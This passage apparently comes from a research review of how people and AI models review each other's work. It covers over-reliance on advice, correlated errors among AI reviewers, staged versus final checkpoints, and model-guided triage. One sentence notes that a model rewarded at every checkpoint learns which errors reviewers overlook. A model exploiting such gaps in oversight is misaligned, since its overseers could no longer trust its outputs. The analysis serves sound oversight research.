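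With evidence-only help, the checker and workers combined reached 91.3% accuracy, up from 89.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the round was open to people who had taken part before. In a final round, unaided workers' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped workers, and seeing the full output with its confidence score made them less accurate. A project that tests an assistant on new reviewers could therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping.

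Experts also rely on wrong advice. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which incorrect recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in AI. Models can also be swayed by people's answers. In another trial the paper cites, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Showing a reviewer the first answer can therefore make the review less independent, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

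Physicians can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The way an assistant presents its advice can reduce over-reliance. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who had to choose which law a piece of online content broke. It compared conventional explanations of the AI's answer with "evaluative" help, which sets out the evidence for and against several options. When the AI was narrowly wrong, people with evaluative help chose the correct law 28 percentage points more often.

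In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant that cited passages helped people check whether lawsuits met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hadn't responded. It raised accuracy by 6.0% and cut review time by over 25%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, and there was no evidence that people missed more. Experts had less success in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), where they used AI to help score brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They typically didn't beat the AI alone at finding individual awakenings, but often did better on total counts when they used it as a quality check.

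### Do AI reviewers miss different errors?

An AI reviewer adds most if it catches what people miss, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Zöller and colleagues' comparison, five language models from around 2024 each left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a given model missed, which is a useful contribution. But the same physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so the cases the models missed were also harder for people.

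When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis. Two models did so more often. As in transcription, comparing a physician's answer with a model's can therefore expose an error even when both are wrong. This doesn't work when the only possible answers are "correct" and "incorrect", because two wrong answers are then always the same.

People had less to add to a newer model's diagnoses. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases. A group of physicians counted as right on a case if more than half of its members were right.

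| Who was right | Before physicians saw the model's answers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups and the model | 16 | 27 |
| Senior physicians and the model | 7 | 5 |
| The model only | 13 | 4 |
| Senior physicians only | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody | 4 | 3 |

Neither group of physicians was right on any case that the model initially got wrong. With the model's help, the senior physicians went from 23 correct cases to 33, still below the model's 36. The sample is small, and individual physicians may have known answers that most of their group didn't.

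Reviews of scientific papers suggest that people and models contribute different criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a human review, about the same as another human reviewer (26%). About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points.

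AI reviewers made the same criticisms as each other far more often than people did. When each criticism in one review was compared with each criticism in another, the two matched 21% of the time for two AI reviewers, about 3% for two people, and 5% for a person and an AI reviewer. The AI reviewers' false alarms were typically objections to practices that are normal in a field, or reports that something was missing when the paper contained it. However, these figures cover only the points reviewers raised, and nobody knew how many faults the papers had.

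*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) measured detection using planted errors. Several models together found 83.3% of them, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. As with the merged lists from code inspection, combining reports can only raise the share of errors found, but it also combines the false alarms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents at the AAAI-26 conference thought AI reviews were better than human ones at identifying technical errors. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

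People may contribute most when they check whether a result makes sense. In the three X-ray experiments in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person often found them by judging whether plots were physically plausible. The percentages leave out errors that neither the person nor the agents noticed.

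Using AI reviewers from different developers is a common way to get varied judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike* also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. AI reviewers may therefore become less independent of each other as they improve.

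Gorbett and colleagues also found only a small benefit from mixing developers. They had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. By the formula given earlier, the share depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, so including a weaker model in a varied pair can offset the benefit of a lower correlation.

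One proposed way to detect some shared errors without an answer key is to ask two reviewers about both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both reviewers accept both claims, they have certainly made an error together. But if both confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method can't distinguish their answers from correct ones, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

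Amoei and colleagues recommend directly measuring the overlap between people's errors and a model's. A hospital would have clinicians and the model answer the same cases separately, then count how often both were wrong. In their invented example, clinicians err on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model on 7.5%, so both would be wrong on about 0.71% if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 1.5%, they share about twice as many errors as expected.

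Such an audit needs a lot of data when errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example limit, not adopting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. If the confidence interval includes that limit, the hospital would have to assess more cases or restrict the model's use. At the error rates in their example, a truly independent pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues knew of no hospital that had published such a comparison for its own cases. A feedback project whose reviews take an hour each could hardly carry out 20,000 of them, though it would need fewer if errors were more common.

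### One final review or several checks

When an AI system works through several steps, reviewers can check its work at the end or along the way. Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues compared these approaches in *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop*, a study for the 2026 ISPOR Europe conference on health economics. Experts reviewed 100 intermediate outputs from an AI system that gathers evidence on whether new cancer drugs are worth paying for. They found errors in 40 and classed 14 of those errors as material.

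| Review | Errors left | Material errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 14 |
| Final output only | 24 | 1 |
| At the midpoint | 14 | 0 |
| At each critical stage | 0 | 0 |

The researchers, who work for the commercial firm Evalueserve, decided in advance which checkpoint could reasonably reveal each type of error and assumed that it would. No reviewer actually caught these errors at the checkpoints, so the zero for staged review is partly an assumption. The study does suggest how many errors may go unseen in a final report, since by the researchers' rules only 16 of the 40 would be visible at the end.

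If reviewers instead caught 70% of the errors they could see, final review would leave about 29 errors, midpoint review 22 and staged review 12. Staged review would do worse than final review only if its detection rate fell below 28%. Reviewers could get careless if they expect someone else to check the next stage, but a drop that large seems unlikely. The extra cost of staged review is a better reason to hesitate, particularly since a single final review left only one material error.

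When an AI system summarizes studies, early checks catch more errors because a reviewer can see which studies it chose and what it extracted from them before the summary obscures those details. Kothari and colleagues expected a different benefit, mainly less wasted work. However, if a developer uses every checkpoint to set the reward, the model will also learn which intermediate errors reviewers overlook.

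### Letting a model choose what people review

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* measured how much work a model can save people by choosing what they review. It used two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers with mathematical training first checked 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items and corrected the errors. They found that about 42% of the translations in each set were wrong.

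A language model then judged each original translation as right, wrong or uncertain, and wrote a replacement unless it judged the original right. People would review the uncertain items first, then those judged wrong, then those judged right. The researchers calculated what share of the items a person would have to review before 90% of each dataset was correct. With the best model, the share was about 20% for FOLIO and 5% for MALLS. Without the model, a person reviewing items in random order would have to review 76%.

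Most of that saving must have come from the model's own replacements, which nobody had reviewed, rather than from better use of human time. A person who reviews 5% of MALLS can correct at most 5% of its items, which would raise the share of correct translations only from 58% to 63%. The replacements helped because the model was good at the task and rarely rejected correct translations. On a third dataset, which had no errors, the method made up to 5% of the items wrong.

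The human reviewer in these calculations was also simulated, and corrected every wrong item. Real reviewers would miss some errors and might accept the model's replacement too readily. The model judged about half of the items right, and more than 97% of those were correct. The original annotators and the model both missed the remaining errors in that group, and people would reach them last.

Epoch AI's AI-assisted review of FrontierMath exposed far more faults than an earlier expert check had, which suggests that models can also direct people to faults in much harder material. But a ranking that works on one kind of material may fail on another. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false claim as riskier 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only about 65% of the time on new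 ones, compared with 50% for guessing.
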